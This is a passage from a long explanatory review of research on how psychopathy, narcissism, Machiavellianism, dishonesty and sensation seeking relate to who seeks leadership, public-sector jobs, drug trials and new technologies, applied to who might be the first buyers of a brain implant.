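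Psychopathic tendencies gave men a slight advantage in becoming leaders but made little difference for women, which the overall figure does not show. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms interpret this as a double standard, in which people excuse ruthlessness in men and punish it in women. They add that organisations are failing to screen out dangerous men. This is a harsher verdict than "overblown" suggests, but the two are compatible, because most leaders can be ordinary even if nothing stops the few who are not.

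A survey of 3,388 members of the general public points to the same conclusion. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* examined how psychopathic traits related to ordinary life, especially leadership. Most of the relationships were small or at best medium, but according to the paper, even small effects can matter across a whole population.

*Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders* (Dolan, 2025) describes the newest meta-analysis in this group, in which Alexander Marbut, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé pooled 163 samples with 510,925 participants to study Machiavellianism. Their results on whether Machiavellian people become leaders were inconsistent. Marbut says such people are no less likely than anyone else to get leadership roles. That is reassuring about self-selection but not about selection by others, because employers were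 evidently not keeping manipulative people out.

Marbut also describes Machiavellian people as averse to risk and psychopathic people as prone to it. If he is right, the two traits should have opposite effects on people's willingness to have surgery for a new brain implant. Machiavellian people may prefer to let others find out whether the operation is safe, then buy the second or third version, which would work better and offer a more reliable advantage. The first patients would therefore more likely be impulsive than calculating.

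| Trait | Source | Evidence | Being chosen to lead | Leading well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | Grijalva and colleagues | 18 samples on being chosen, 32 on leading well | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Psychopathy | Landay and colleagues | 92 samples in total | Weak positive | Weak negative |
| Machiavellianism | Dolan, on Marbut and colleagues | 163 samples in total | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

Most studies of leaders measure personality and position at about the same time, so they cannot rule out that holding power made people nastier. *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and Soto, 2020) describes two studies that avoided this problem. The researchers tested people's personalities before they entered the job market and, about 14 years later, asked how much power they had at work. Selfish, combative and manipulative people had gained no more power than others.

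Medical Xpress (2020) reports that two effects cancelled out. Disagreeable people behaved more dominantly, which helped them, but they were also less generous and considerate, which cost them allies. Anderson cautioned that the findings do not directly cover electoral politics, but he expected politicians to need allies too.

This explanation suggests that implants are more worrying than leadership positions, because colleagues can hold back a selfish person at work by refusing to cooperate, but nobody needs allies to buy a device. If selfish people want power more than others do but mostly fail to get it because colleagues resist them, the evidence on who becomes a leader will understate how many of them would seek power they could buy. We can't tell from these meta-analyses how much more selfish people want power, because the studies measure who leads, not who would like to.

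Whether selection by others keeps out people with dark traits also depends on who is choosing. *Relationship Between Leadership, Personality, and the Dark Triad in Workplace*, a review of earlier research, includes a study of which leaders people prefer. People's own dark triad scores accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in how much they liked leaders with dark traits, beyond what age, gender and employment status explained. Callous people may therefore be poor judges of whom to admit next, which would matter if the first implant users had any say over who followed them.

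### Leading well, and for whom

Narcissists are about as good at leading as everyone else, according to their colleagues. Across 32 samples with 5,593 people, Grijalva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.03 between narcissism and leadership effectiveness, which they could not distinguish from zero. But narcissists tended to rate themselves as more effective. The correlation was 0.29 when leaders rated their own effectiveness and 0.04 when their supervisors rated it. A clinic that asked candidates how responsibly they would use an implant could expect narcissists to overrate themselves in a similar way.

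The average of roughly zero may hide a curved relationship between narcissism and leadership effectiveness. In six of these samples, with 1,713 working adults in total, the researchers found that leaders with middling narcissism scores were more effective than those at either end. The suggested reason is that mild narcissism is mostly confidence. Many people will agree that they have a natural talent for influencing others, which probably helps a leader, but far fewer will agree that they show off whenever they get the chance, and the traits behind that answer tend to annoy people. But the curve explained less than half of one per cent of the variation in effectiveness and was statistically significant in only two of the six samples. All six came from Hogan Assessment Systems, which sells the narcissism questionnaire used in the analysis and employed one of the researchers.

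Landay and colleagues found similar small curves for psychopathy. On average, psychopathic tendencies had a weak negative correlation with effectiveness and a moderate negative one with transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire people and help them develop. A newer meta-analysis of 166 samples found that psychopathic traits harm job performance among employees in general, according to PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*.

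But effectiveness is the wrong measure of whether someone is safe to empower. A supervisor may rate a ruthless manager as effective because of excellent sales figures. Subordinates are better placed to notice abuse. According to Dolan, Machiavellianism explained nearly half of the variation in how followers rated their relationship with their leader, and more than a quarter of the variation in abusive supervision. These are equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.7 and 0.5, about three to four times as large as the correlation between narcissism and becoming a leader.

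These figures are probably too large, because many of the underlying studies relied on subjective ratings, and an employee who hates a manager is likely to describe that manager as both scheming and abusive. *No Regard for Those Who Need It* provides a cleaner comparison, because the leaders answered the questions about psychopathy and their subordinates rated how selfishly the leaders behaved. The correlation was a modest 0.24, but it supports the fifth step of the argument about first users, that some of these traits make people more likely to misuse a position.

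How much the misuse harms the leader's own career seems to depend on how well the leader reads and influences colleagues. In *Machiavellian Leader Effectiveness*, a study of 153 leaders, Machiavellianism was associated with better leadership among those who had this skill and worse leadership among those who lacked it. This may be why the pooled results are so inconsistent. It also suggests that the manipulative people who survive at the top are the ones superiors find hardest to recognise. Marbut says that bosses and peers often do not realise how badly the worst Machiavellians treat their staff, and he recommends interviewing subordinates under guaranteed anonymity. Doctors who screen candidates for implants do not normally speak to people who have worked for the candidates.

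### Whether power changes people or frees them

All of this assumes that the traits people bring to power determine how they use it. If power made nearly everyone worse, the choice of first users would matter less, because even a carefully selected group would behave badly. Experimenters can test this by randomly giving some people power, or a feeling of it.

The best-known evidence that power brings out traits people already have comes from DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*. They measured moral identity, meaning how important being caring, fair, generous and so on is to a person's sense of self. In the experiment, as described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, 102 undergraduates wrote about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each student then took between 0 and 10 points from a pool of 500 that they believed they shared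 with other people. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if the group exceeded a limit unknown to the students, the pool would run out and nobody would win.

| What the student wrote about | Low moral identity | High moral identity |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | About 6.5 points | About 6.5 points |
| Feeling powerful | 7.5 points | About 5.5 points |

Feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity greedier and people with a strong one more generous, by about one point each. DeCelles and colleagues traced the effect to moral awareness, because when they felt powerful, people with a weak moral identity thought less about the consequences for others and people with a strong one thought more. A survey of 173 working adults produced a similar pattern. More assertive people were more likely to say they had cheated their employer in the past week if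 their moral identity scores were low, and less likely if their scores were high.

The students who had written about an ordinary day took the same number of points whatever their moral identity, so their ordinary behaviour gave no hint of what they would do when they felt powerful. Their answers to a short questionnaire did give a hint, but someone being screened for an implant could lie.

This result deserves some caution. Remembering a time when you felt powerful is very different from having power. Many experiments using such brief reminders have failed to replicate, and the stakes in this one were small.

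In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues gave participants actual power over other people's money. They randomly varied how many followers each leader had and how many options the leader had for dividing a payment with those followers. More options gave leaders more freedom to act selfishly. Leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way. Because the assignment was random, differences in character cannot easily explain this difference, so some of the effect of power seems to be a real change in how people think.

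The two sets of findings can both be right. Power may weaken moral reasoning a little in most people and do the most damage in those who had few scruples to begin with. The effect may also depend on what a culture teaches people about power. Nautilus describes experiments in which feeling powerful made European Americans more selfish and Asian Americans less so. Power brought to mind words about entitlement for the European Americans and words about responsibility for the Asian Americans. Responsibility is also the quality Winter had looked for in his stories.

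## Honesty and the choice of a government career

Most studies of leaders observe people whom colleagues, employers or voters have already chosen. Economists have come closer to pure self-selection by asking students whether they would like to work for the government. The students have not yet held office, so the job cannot have corrupted them. Their honesty matters because officials decide who gets a licence, a contract or a benefit, and a dishonest official can sell those decisions. Two studies used very similar methods and found that students who cheated in a dice game were more interested in government work than other students in India, but less interested in Denmark.

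### Measuring dishonesty with dice

Asking people whether they cheat is of little use, because cheats can lie about it. Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi instead had Swiss students roll a die in private and report the result, with different payments for different numbers. Nobody could prove that any one student had lied, but 62 per cent reported one of the two best-paid numbers, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance.

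A single die roll shows only how much a group cheats. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) had students in India each roll a die 42 times, so that they could also estimate how dishonest each student was. Students earned half a rupee for every point they reported. An honest student would average 3.5 points a roll, or 147 in total, and only about one honest student in 100 would pass 173 by luck. The typical student reported 164 points, and 34 per cent reported 173 or more. Students claimed about 19 fives and sixes on average, compared with the 14 expected by chance.

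*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2018) used an online dice game with students in Denmark. A student thinks of a number from 1 to 6, watches a die roll on the screen, then reports the number she had in mind. She earns 2 kroner, about 33 US cents, each time the number she reports matches the roll. Over 40 rounds, an honest student can expect 6.7 matches and will very rarely get more than 13.

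Suppose a student reports 20 matches. If she claimed a match in 16 rounds regardless of what she had guessed, and was honest in the other 24, she would win all 16 and about one in six of the 24, which is 4 more. That makes 20, so the best estimate is that she cheated in 16 rounds out of 40, or 40 per cent of the time. The general formula is

cheat rate = 6/5 × (matches / 40 − 1/6).

Luck makes the estimate too unreliable to justify accusing anyone with a middling score, and an unlucky honest student can get a negative estimated cheat rate. These errors largely cancel out when researchers compare hundreds of people. On average, the Danish students cheated 42 per cent of the time. Barfort and colleagues estimate that 14 to 17 per cent of them hardly cheated at all, while 17 to 23 per cent cheated nearly every time.

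### Bangalore and Copenhagen

Hanna and Wang recruited final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore, mostly in commerce, choosing subjects whose graduates go into both government and business. Barfort and colleagues invited random samples of law, economics and political science students at the University of Copenhagen, and 29 per cent took part. At the time, all of Denmark's deputy secretaries and about 40 per cent of its members of parliament had a degree in one of these three subjects.

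| | India | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 669 | 862 |
| Game | 42 private dice rolls | 40 guesses on a computer |
| Scored higher than about 99 per cent of honest players would | 34% | 60% |
| Measure of wanting a government job | Said they preferred one (43%) | Ranked public administration in their top two of eight kinds of job (42%) |
| Main result | Students with above-median dice scores were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want one | Students who wanted one cheated 36% of the time, and the others 46% |
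| Approximate d for dishonesty, those who wanted the job against the rest | 0.17 | −0.26 |

The 6.3-point difference in India is not statistically significant by the usual standard, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 14 points. Hanna and Wang get a firmer result from the full range of scores, where each additional standard deviation in dice points raised the probability of wanting a government job by 4.2 percentage points. Since 43 per cent of the students wanted one, the two groups' average scores differed by roughly 0.042 / (0.43 × 0.57) = 0.17 standard deviations. The Danish figure is the 10-point gap in cheat rates divided by the standard deviation of 0.396. Both gaps are small, and much smaller than most of the gaps between Carnahan and McFarland's prison-study and plain-study volunteers.

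People tend to cheat more when they only have to misreport a guess, as in the Danish game, so the higher level of cheating in Denmark does not mean that Danes are less honest than Indians. The two games probably measure the same trait, because in both countries men cheated more than women, students who gave less to charity cheated more, and school or university grades had no significant relationship with cheating.

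By 2017, 155 of the Danish students had graduated and found work, and the job preferences they had stated earlier predicted whether they had gone into public administration. When Barfort and colleagues compared cheating by actual job instead of preference, the difference was about the same, but with so few people it was not statistically significant.

### From dice to real misconduct

To test whether people who cheat for small stakes also abuse a public office, Hanna and Wang gave the dice game to 165 government nurses in the state of Karnataka. Hanna and another colleague, Iqbal Dhaliwal, had checked these nurses' attendance through surprise visits over about two years. The government would not allow cash prizes, so the nurses played for sweets. Those with above-median scores were 7.5 percentage points less likely to be at work when an inspector arrived (7.1 in the paper's introduction).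 The difference is only just statistically significant. As a check, Hanna and Wang confirmed that a nurse's score did not predict whether the doctor at the same clinic turned up.

The nurses' opinions about bribery and promotion did not predict their attendance, so asking implant candidates about ethics may be a poor way to screen them. A game that does not look like a test of honesty may work better, though perhaps only until candidates learn its purpose.

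Dishonesty may also depend on who the victim is. In a second game, Hanna and Wang's students could earn more by sending a false message to another student. Those who lied at every opportunity were no more likely than others to want a government job. The Indian result may therefore apply to people who would cheat an institution but not to those who would cheat another person. This fits the absent nurses, who collected salaries for days they had not worked.

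### Pay, corruption and public service

Hanna and Wang describe the choice of career with a simple inequality. A person prefers the government if

k + g(P, C) > f(A).

Here k is the government salary, which in India depends little on performance, and f(A) is the private salary the person could earn, which rises with ability, A. The value the person places on everything else about the government job is g(P, C). It is larger for people who enjoy serving the public (P) and for people who are willing to take bribes or skip work (C). Someone who could earn 60,000 rupees in business will accept a government salary of 40,000 only if g(P, C) is worth more than 20,000 to them.

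Both the public-spirited and the corrupt have a reason to accept a lower salary, so the inequality does not predict which kind of person will apply. In India, dishonest students were keener on government work, and so were students who kept more money for themselves when they could give it to charity. In Denmark, the students who gave more were both more honest and more likely to want public administration. In explaining these patterns, Hanna and Wang emphasise the gains available from corruption in India, while Barfort and colleagues emphasise pay and the desire to help others.

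Graduates in the three Danish subjects typically start on about 5,000 kroner a month more in the private sector than in the public sector. Students who ranked pay among the two most important features of a job cheated 8 percentage points more than others and were 20 points less likely to want public administration. Nineteen per cent of the more dishonest half of students chose finance, the best-paid option, as their first preference, compared with 9 per cent of the more honest half. When Barfort and colleagues compared students who gave similar amounts to charity and cared similarly about pay, the gap in cheating between those who wanted public administration and those who did not shrank by 30 per cent. The rest of the gap may have other causes, or the two measures may have been too crude to capture students' motives fully.

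Willingness to gamble does not explain the Danish result. Students who chose riskier coin-flip lotteries were not significantly more dishonest than those who chose safer ones. The stakes were at most 200 kroner, so this is weak evidence about who would accept brain surgery, but it does not support the idea that people who tolerate risk are also untrustworthy.

### What would tell the explanations apart

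Comparing India with Denmark cannot show whether pay or corruption matters more, because the two countries differ in both and in many other ways. A researcher would need to change one while holding the other constant. Barfort and colleagues did this for pay, using hypothetical salaries, by asking each student to choose between their preferred public and private jobs at nine different salary gaps.

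When the private job paid 20,000 kroner a month more, the students who still chose the public job cheated 31 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for those who chose the private one. At the realistic gap of 5,000 kroner, the difference was 9 percentage points. The difference narrowed as public pay rose, and once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more, the public sector attracted the less honest group. This reversal is uncertain because few students chose the lower-paid sector when the gap was very large. The trend is clearer, with each 1,000 kroner added to public pay relative to private pay reducing the public sector's advantage in honesty by about 0.4 percentage points.

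This is the best evidence in either study that rewards can change the direction of self-selection, because the offer changed while the students, their country and their honesty stayed the same. But the salaries were hypothetical, and Barfort and colleagues caution that higher pay could still reduce corruption elsewhere, for example by giving officials more to lose if they are caught.

They could not vary how corrupt the students believed the public sector to be. Russia provides a partial test, since corruption is common there. If opportunities for corruption were enough to attract dishonest people, Russian students should resemble Indian ones. But when Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues (2021) studied students at two Russian universities in *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption is Widespread*, they found that those who behaved dishonestly or corruptly in games tended to prefer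 the private sector, especially finance, as in Denmark. Opportunities for corruption may still attract dishonest people in India, but they evidently do not do so everywhere. In PONARS Eurasia's *Self-Selection into the Public Sector When Corruption Is Widespread*, Gans-Morse asks why Russia's public sector remains so corrupt if such people avoid it. The harm done by hiring, or by the job itself, may outweigh the benefit of self-selection.

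Other results are also mixed. Hanna and Wang cite a study of 60 Indonesian students in which behaviour in a bribery game did not predict who wanted a government job, and a study of 74 Indian students in which cheating did predict this. Wang said in The Harvard Crimson's *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service* (2013) that the results from India do not necessarily apply to other countries.

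Even a job that involves the use of force can attract better-than-average people. Friebel, Kosfeld and Thielmann (2019) had German police applicants play a trust game, in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. The applicants returned a larger share than people who had not applied. They also spent more on rewarding and punishing other players when they could enforce cooperation as a third party. Like the men who answered Carnahan and McFarland's prison advertisement, they had chosen a setting in which some people control others, but they seem to have wanted to enforce the rules fairly. Perhaps the public image of the German police attracts a different kind of person than that of an American prison.

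An implant sold as a way to get ahead would be more like a Danish job in finance than one in public administration, because it would mainly benefit the user. If the Danish pattern carried over, the buyers would be slightly less honest than average, while volunteers for medical research might be more honest. No direct evidence supports either prediction, and the differences in the dice studies were small.

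Small differences could grow if the first people to join a group influence who joins next. Barfort and colleagues suggest that Denmark's public sector may stay honest partly because its honesty attracts honest recruits. Conversely, early implant users who became known for ruthlessness might put off more scrupulous people. Nobody has followed a new profession or technology from its beginning to see how strong this effect is.

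Self-selection also does not keep dishonest people out entirely. Among Danish students who almost never cheated, 53 per cent wanted to work in public administration, compared with around 35 per cent of those who cheated at least half the time. Denmark's public sector therefore attracts many dishonest applicants, and its low corruption must depend partly on how it supervises them.

### Able people in office

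Even if public office attracts honest people, it might attract incompetent ones. Talented people give up more salary than others do when they enter politics, and they can enjoy the benefits of good government while leaving the work to others. Economic models therefore predict that less able people will be more willing to run for office. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, tested this prediction with records on the whole population of Sweden, including all its municipal politicians and national legislators.

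The prediction was wrong for Sweden. In an earlier draft, Dal Bó and colleagues report that politicians were on average "significantly smarter and better leaders" than the people they represented. To check whether this was only because politicians came from privileged homes, the researchers compared them with their own siblings, and the politicians still had the advantage. Judged by their parents' earnings and occupations, politicians also came from all parts of society in roughly the same proportions as everyone else, partly because those from poorer families were especially able.

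These politicians chose to run, but parties also had to nominate them and voters had to elect them, so the study cannot show whether able Swedes are keener to enter politics or just more likely to succeed. It does show that self-selection and selection by others can together put capable people in power, even though the pay gives them a reason to stay away.

However, ability did not predict cheating in either country, whether measured by grades in Denmark or by tests of memory and reasoning in India. India fills many government posts through highly competitive written examinations, and Hanna and Wang conclude that choosing the most able applicants would not change how honest the civil service is. A clinic that offered implants only to exceptionally able people would likewise fail to screen out cheats, and those it accepted might be better at avoiding detection.

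## Sensation seeking in drug-trial volunteers and early technology adopters

A government job carries little physical danger, so the dice studies can't show who would agree to an operation that few people have had. The argument about first users depends on risk-tolerant people coming forward sooner than others. Researchers can check this in two existing groups. Healthy volunteers in early drug trials risk physical harm, and people who buy a new kind of device soon after its launch risk being disappointed by it. The drug-trial volunteers score higher on sensation seeking than people who decline, by a wide margin in the best study. The evidence on early buyers is weaker. Whether people who accept danger for themselves are also more dangerous to others is a separate question.

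### Four kinds of sensation seeking

The American psychologist Marvin Zuckerman and three colleagues published the first Sensation Seeking Scale in 1964. According to *Sensation seeking* (2018), a review of research on the trait, Zuckerman suspected that some people are chronically under-aroused and look for stimulation to reach the level they prefer. In the fifth version of his scale, people choose between two statements 40 times. They get a point for each sensation-seeking choice, giving a total out of 40 and a score out of 10 for each of four parts.

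The sample statements in the table come from *Sensation Seeking, Non-contextual Decision Making, and Driving Abilities*, which describes an experiment with a moped simulator. Oswald, Wand and colleagues calculated the correlations from the answers of 114 healthy young adults in Baltimore and reported them in *Volunteerism and Self-Selection Bias in Human Positron Emission Tomography Neuroimaging Research* (2013).

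| Part | Meaning | Sample statement | Correlation with thrill seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrill and adventure seeking | Desire for physically dangerous activities | "I would like to try parachute jumping" | – |
| Experience seeking | Desire for new experiences of the mind and senses | "I like to try new foods that I have never tasted before" | 0.37 |
| Disinhibition | Desire to let go in company, for example at parties | "I often like to get high, drinking liquor or smoking marijuana" | 0.34 |
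| Boredom susceptibility | Dislike of repetition, in work and in people | "I get bored seeing the same old faces" | 0.21 |

The parts of the sensation-seeking scale are only loosely related. Thrill seeking and disinhibition have a correlation of 0.34, so one accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in the other. A sober mountaineer and a heavy drinker with no interest in mountains could both have a total score of 20.

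Boredom susceptibility is also harder to measure than thrill seeking or disinhibition. In the original English sample, the internal consistency of its questions (how well the answers agree with one another, on a scale up to 1) was 0.65 for men and 0.59 for women, compared with about 0.8 for the other two traits. A study may therefore find no link with boredom susceptibility because it measured the trait poorly.

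Oswald and colleagues quote a definition of sensation seeking from Zuckerman and a co-author in which people take risks "for the sake of such stimulation". Someone who accepted brain surgery to get ahead of business rivals would be taking the risk for another reason, and might have an ordinary sensation-seeking score. The scale can identify people who would enjoy being first, but it would miss those who disliked the danger and thought the advantage was worth it.

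### Who accepts an experimental drug

A phase 1 trial is the earliest stage of testing a drug in people, usually healthy volunteers. *Healthy subjects volunteering for Phase I studies*, by Almeida, Kashdan and colleagues, lists frequent blood samples, several days of confinement and possible side effects among the reasons not to volunteer.

The simplest way to find out what kind of people volunteer is to compare their scores on a personality test with its norms, the average scores of people who took it earlier. *Self-selection for personality variables among healthy volunteers* (Pieters, Jennekens-Schinkel and colleagues, 1992) compared 103 Dutch students taking part in drug research with such norms. The students scored higher for sensation seeking as a whole, thrill seeking and disinhibition. They were also more outgoing and "more tolerant or less impulsive".

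Comparisons with test norms may understate the difference, though. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, warns that the norms for personality tests also come from volunteers. If volunteers of every kind differ from the public in the same direction, comparing one group of volunteers with another will make the gap with the public look too small.

Oswald and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting in two steps. They first advertised a study involving an interview, questionnaires and computer tasks. Before the 114 participants left, the researchers told them about a second study, with an amphetamine injection and two 90-minute brain scans using a radioactive tracer. Forty-nine agreed and 65 declined. Amphetamine is a familiar drug, so this was not a first-in-human trial, but none of the participants had ever taken a stimulant.

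Those who agreed averaged 20.9 points on sensation seeking, against 15.8 for those who declined, and scored higher on each of the scale's four parts. Dividing the difference in average scores by the standard deviation within the groups gives d = 5.1 / 6.2 = 0.82, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 1.2. That is close to the largest gap in Carnahan and McFarland's prison study, and about three times the larger of the two gaps in dishonesty among students who wanted government jobs. Of the men, 54 per cent agreed, against 33 per cent of the women, but most of this difference disappeared once the researchers took sensation seeking into account.

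The gap came mainly from cautious people saying no. Oswald and colleagues divided the scores into lower, middle and upper bands. Their percentages imply that only 6 of the 41 people in the lower band (15 per cent) agreed to the scans, compared with 43 of the other 73 (59 per cent). Among both those who agreed and those who refused, people outside the lower band were split fairly evenly between the middle and upper bands. So the volunteers were mostly ordinary people, with few of the most cautious among them. The words "of prison life" may similarly have put off gentler students. An implant might put off the middle band as well, which would leave a more unusual group.

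Although the volunteers scored higher on sensation seeking, they described themselves as less impulsive than the people who declined (d = −0.43) and as more competent. They did no worse on a card game that rewards players for avoiding tempting choices that lead to losses. They were also less open to new ideas and values, which is odd for people who seek new experiences. With so many comparisons in one small study, a few of these differences may be due to chance, but the difference in sensation seeking is probably too large to be.

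Screening did little to change the mix of personalities. Before anyone could choose whether to take part, the researchers excluded people with a history of psychiatric disorder, recent users of illegal drugs and anyone afraid of needles, which probably removed some candidates from both ends of the sensation-seeking scale. Of the 49 who agreed to take part, 20 completed the scans. Almost half of the others failed medical checks, and the rest dropped out, most often for lack of time. Those who finished did not differ from those who didn't in sensation seeking or the other traits the researchers compared. Checking implant candidates only for physical fitness would probably not reduce the skew either.

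Almeida and colleagues found a similar pattern in Portugal with a different trait. They gave 110 people who had never been in a trial the consent information for a real phase 1 study and asked whether they would take part. The 51 who said yes scored higher on exploration, the part of a curiosity questionnaire that covers seeking novelty and challenge. The correlation between exploration and willingness was 0.34, equivalent to a d of about 0.7. The willing group was also more confident that they could start difficult tasks and persist with them. People who say yes might not enrol, but on both questionnaires the 51 resembled 216 people who had enrolled in trials at the same drug company.

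### What the money changes

Almeida and colleagues cite five earlier studies as evidence that volunteers usually report payment as their main motive, followed by reasons such as free medical check-ups, helping science and curiosity. Some people treat trials as a source of regular income. Fukase and Bompart (2026), in *Over-volunteering in Phase I clinical trials*, used a Japanese registry to study volunteers who ignore the compulsory gap between trials, usually to earn more.

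Money and temperament can both matter because they affect different stages of the decision. Needing cash gives a student a reason to read the advertisement, but more timid students who need cash will look for other work, such as bar work. Almeida and colleagues tried to recruit people who resembled real trial volunteers in age, income and education. Ninety per cent of those who accepted earned no more than the average wage in industry and services, as did 82 per cent of those who refused. Because the two groups had such similar incomes, poverty can't explain much of the difference in their decisions.

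People would pay for an early implant on general sale, whereas drug-trial volunteers are paid. Many of those volunteers accepted the risk for the fee and may have had no other strong motive. Implant buyers would all have some other reason to want the device, such as curiosity, ambition or the thrill of being first, so drug trials may understate how unusual the buyers would be. The existing evidence would apply more closely to a medical trial that paid its implant volunteers.

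### Buying a new technology early

The American sociologist Everett Rogers gave researchers their standard terms for early buyers in his book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He assumed that the dates when people adopt something new follow a bell curve, and he divided adopters into groups by their distance from the average date. Innovators, for example, adopt more than two standard deviations before it. The last column of the table applies his percentages to a hypothetical device that 10 million people eventually buy.

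| Category | Share of all adopters | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | First 250,000 |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | Up to 1.6 million |
| Early majority | 34% | Up to 5 million |
| Late majority | 34% | Up to 8.4 million |
| Laggards | 16% | Up to 10 million |

Rogers described innovators as venturesome people who can afford a failed purchase, and early adopters as respected members of their communities whom others copy. On his account, early adopters need not be unusual even if innovators are. His categories are also very broad for this question. The first 1,000 users of the invented device would be the first 0.01 per cent, and consumer surveys rarely reach people who adopt that early.

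Cummings, Cahill and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological predictors of consumer-level virtual reality technology adoption and usage*, studied actual ownership, whereas many surveys ask only whether people intend to buy something. They compared 737 people who owned a virtual reality headset with 268 who did not, using answers collected in 2018 and 2020, when few households had one. Owners scored much higher on sensation seeking (d = 1.20).

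That figure almost certainly overstates how much sensation seeking affects buying. The owners averaged 37 years old and the non-owners 53, and younger people generally seek more sensation, but the comparison did not adjust for age. The questionnaire, which was not Zuckerman's, also includes a statement about being among the first to sign up for a free trip to the moon or another planet, which comes close to asking people whether they are early adopters. The owners also scored slightly higher on fear of new things, which usually goes with low sensation seeking, so perhaps some of them tended to agree with any statement they were given.

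Cummings and colleagues also asked the owners when they had bought their first headset, which is a more direct test of the argument about first users. Sensation seeking had almost no relation to how early they bought once the researchers accounted for age, gender and other traits, and neither did general enthusiasm for innovations. The earliest buyers were people who easily lose themselves in a film or a game. Since virtual reality was still uncommon, nearly all the owners may count as early adopters by Rogers's standards, and sensation seeking could still distinguish them from people who never bought a headset.

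*Smart Sport Watch Usage* (2024) found different results for a less exciting device, a watch that tracks exercise. It surveyed 315 people in Israel, most of them students. Users and non-users did not differ significantly in overall sensation seeking, and users scored lower on disinhibition. The groups differed more clearly in their attitudes to technology, with users keener to try new devices (d = 0.51) and less distrustful of them (d = −0.50). The researchers had expected sensation seekers to avoid the watches because monitoring would limit their freedom. These watches were common by 2024, so the survey is better evidence about who likes such a device than about who first owned one.

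In *Consumer innovativeness and perceived risk*, a study of 746 people, participants were more likely to have adopted high-technology products if they enjoyed new ideas or closely followed that type of product. Novelty seeking did not predict acceptance of enhancement in surveys from Graz, Austria.

Headsets appeal to people who want intense experiences, and sports watches to those who want to monitor themselves. An implant could attract either group, depending on what it did. But headsets and watches don't require surgery, so the drug studies are a better guide to who would accept an implant's physical risk. Earphones that read brain signals would have more in common with the watches.

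### Danger to oneself and danger to others

Some sensation seekers hurt others. Oswald and colleagues report that earlier research had linked high sensation-seeking scores to crime, antisocial behaviour and reckless driving, as well as to dangerous sports, gambling and drug use. A reckless driver may kill a pedestrian without wishing anyone harm. But these links concern the trait as a whole, and evidence from people who take extreme physical risks suggests that its parts have different implications.

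Discover's *The Surprising Personality Traits of Extreme Adventurers* describes a study in which mountaineers scored higher than non-climbers on thrill seeking and experience seeking but not on disinhibition. Members of a dangerous expedition to the North Pole showed little sensation seeking of any kind and had a lot of self-control. An expedition whose members lacked self-control would soon be in trouble, so self-controlled people may be the only ones who get chosen or who last.

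Of the four parts of sensation seeking, disinhibition is the most likely to predict harm to others, because it concerns loss of restraint around other people. Thrill seeking is the least likely, since a person can satisfy it alone, for example by climbing. Boredom susceptibility might also matter if it makes people tire quickly of friends and obligations, but the questions that measure it are the least reliable. The case is circumstantial, because nobody seems to have measured all four parts in drug-trial volunteers or early technology buyers and then followed them to see who hurt other people.

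If disinhibition is the worrying part of sensation seeking, the drug-trial volunteers are less reassuring than the mountaineers. Pieters and colleagues and Oswald and colleagues both found that the volunteers scored high on disinhibition as well as thrill seeking. Results from more direct measures of ill will are mixed. The psychologist Hans Eysenck's personality questionnaire includes a scale called psychoticism, which, despite its name, mostly measures coldness, hostility and disregard for rules. Ball, McLaren and Morrison (1993), in *The personality structure of 'normal' volunteers*, found low psychoticism among 65 people in a phase 1 trial. But *Personality vulnerabilities and adverse event reporting in phase 1 clinical studies*, a review published in 2024, concludes that researchers have repeatedly found higher psychoticism in such volunteers than in the general population. The findings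 may conflict because different trials attract different people.

Volunteers can score much higher than average on sensation seeking without being much more callous. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between the two traits is 0.3. Volunteers who are 0.82 standard deviations higher on sensation seeking would then be about 0.82 × 0.3 = 0.25 standard deviations more callous, if nothing else set them apart.

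The study by Oswald and colleagues allows a rough check for callousness because it measured agreeableness, the tendency to be trusting, sympathetic and helpful. Callous people should score low on it. Although the volunteers differed widely from those who declined in their appetite for risk, they scored slightly higher on agreeableness, by 0.22 standard deviations. The confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.60, so the volunteers might be a little less agreeable, but probably not by as much as a quarter of a standard deviation. The participants rated themselves, and the study had already excluded anyone with a psychiatric history.

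### Rescuers and organ donors

Risk tolerance also turns up in people nobody would call dangerous. A lifeboat volunteer may risk drowning to save a stranger, and a living kidney donor has an operation with no medical benefit to themselves. Readiness to accept surgery is not a warning sign in itself, since kidney donors show it too.

*Prosocial and antisocial aspects of personality* (Gomà-i-Freixanet, 1995) compared 77 men in prison for armed robbery, 332 men who practised dangerous sports and 170 people who took physical risks in ways that helped others. All three groups face danger, so a trait they share cannot explain why only one of them robs people, and any trait that sets the robbers apart is a better candidate. One weakness of the sample is that imprisoned robbers may be more impulsive than robbers who were not caught. *Prosocial and antisocial aspects of personality in women* (Gomà-i-Freixanet,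 2001) repeated the comparison with 43 armed robbers, 52 sportswomen and 74 women whose risk-taking helped others.

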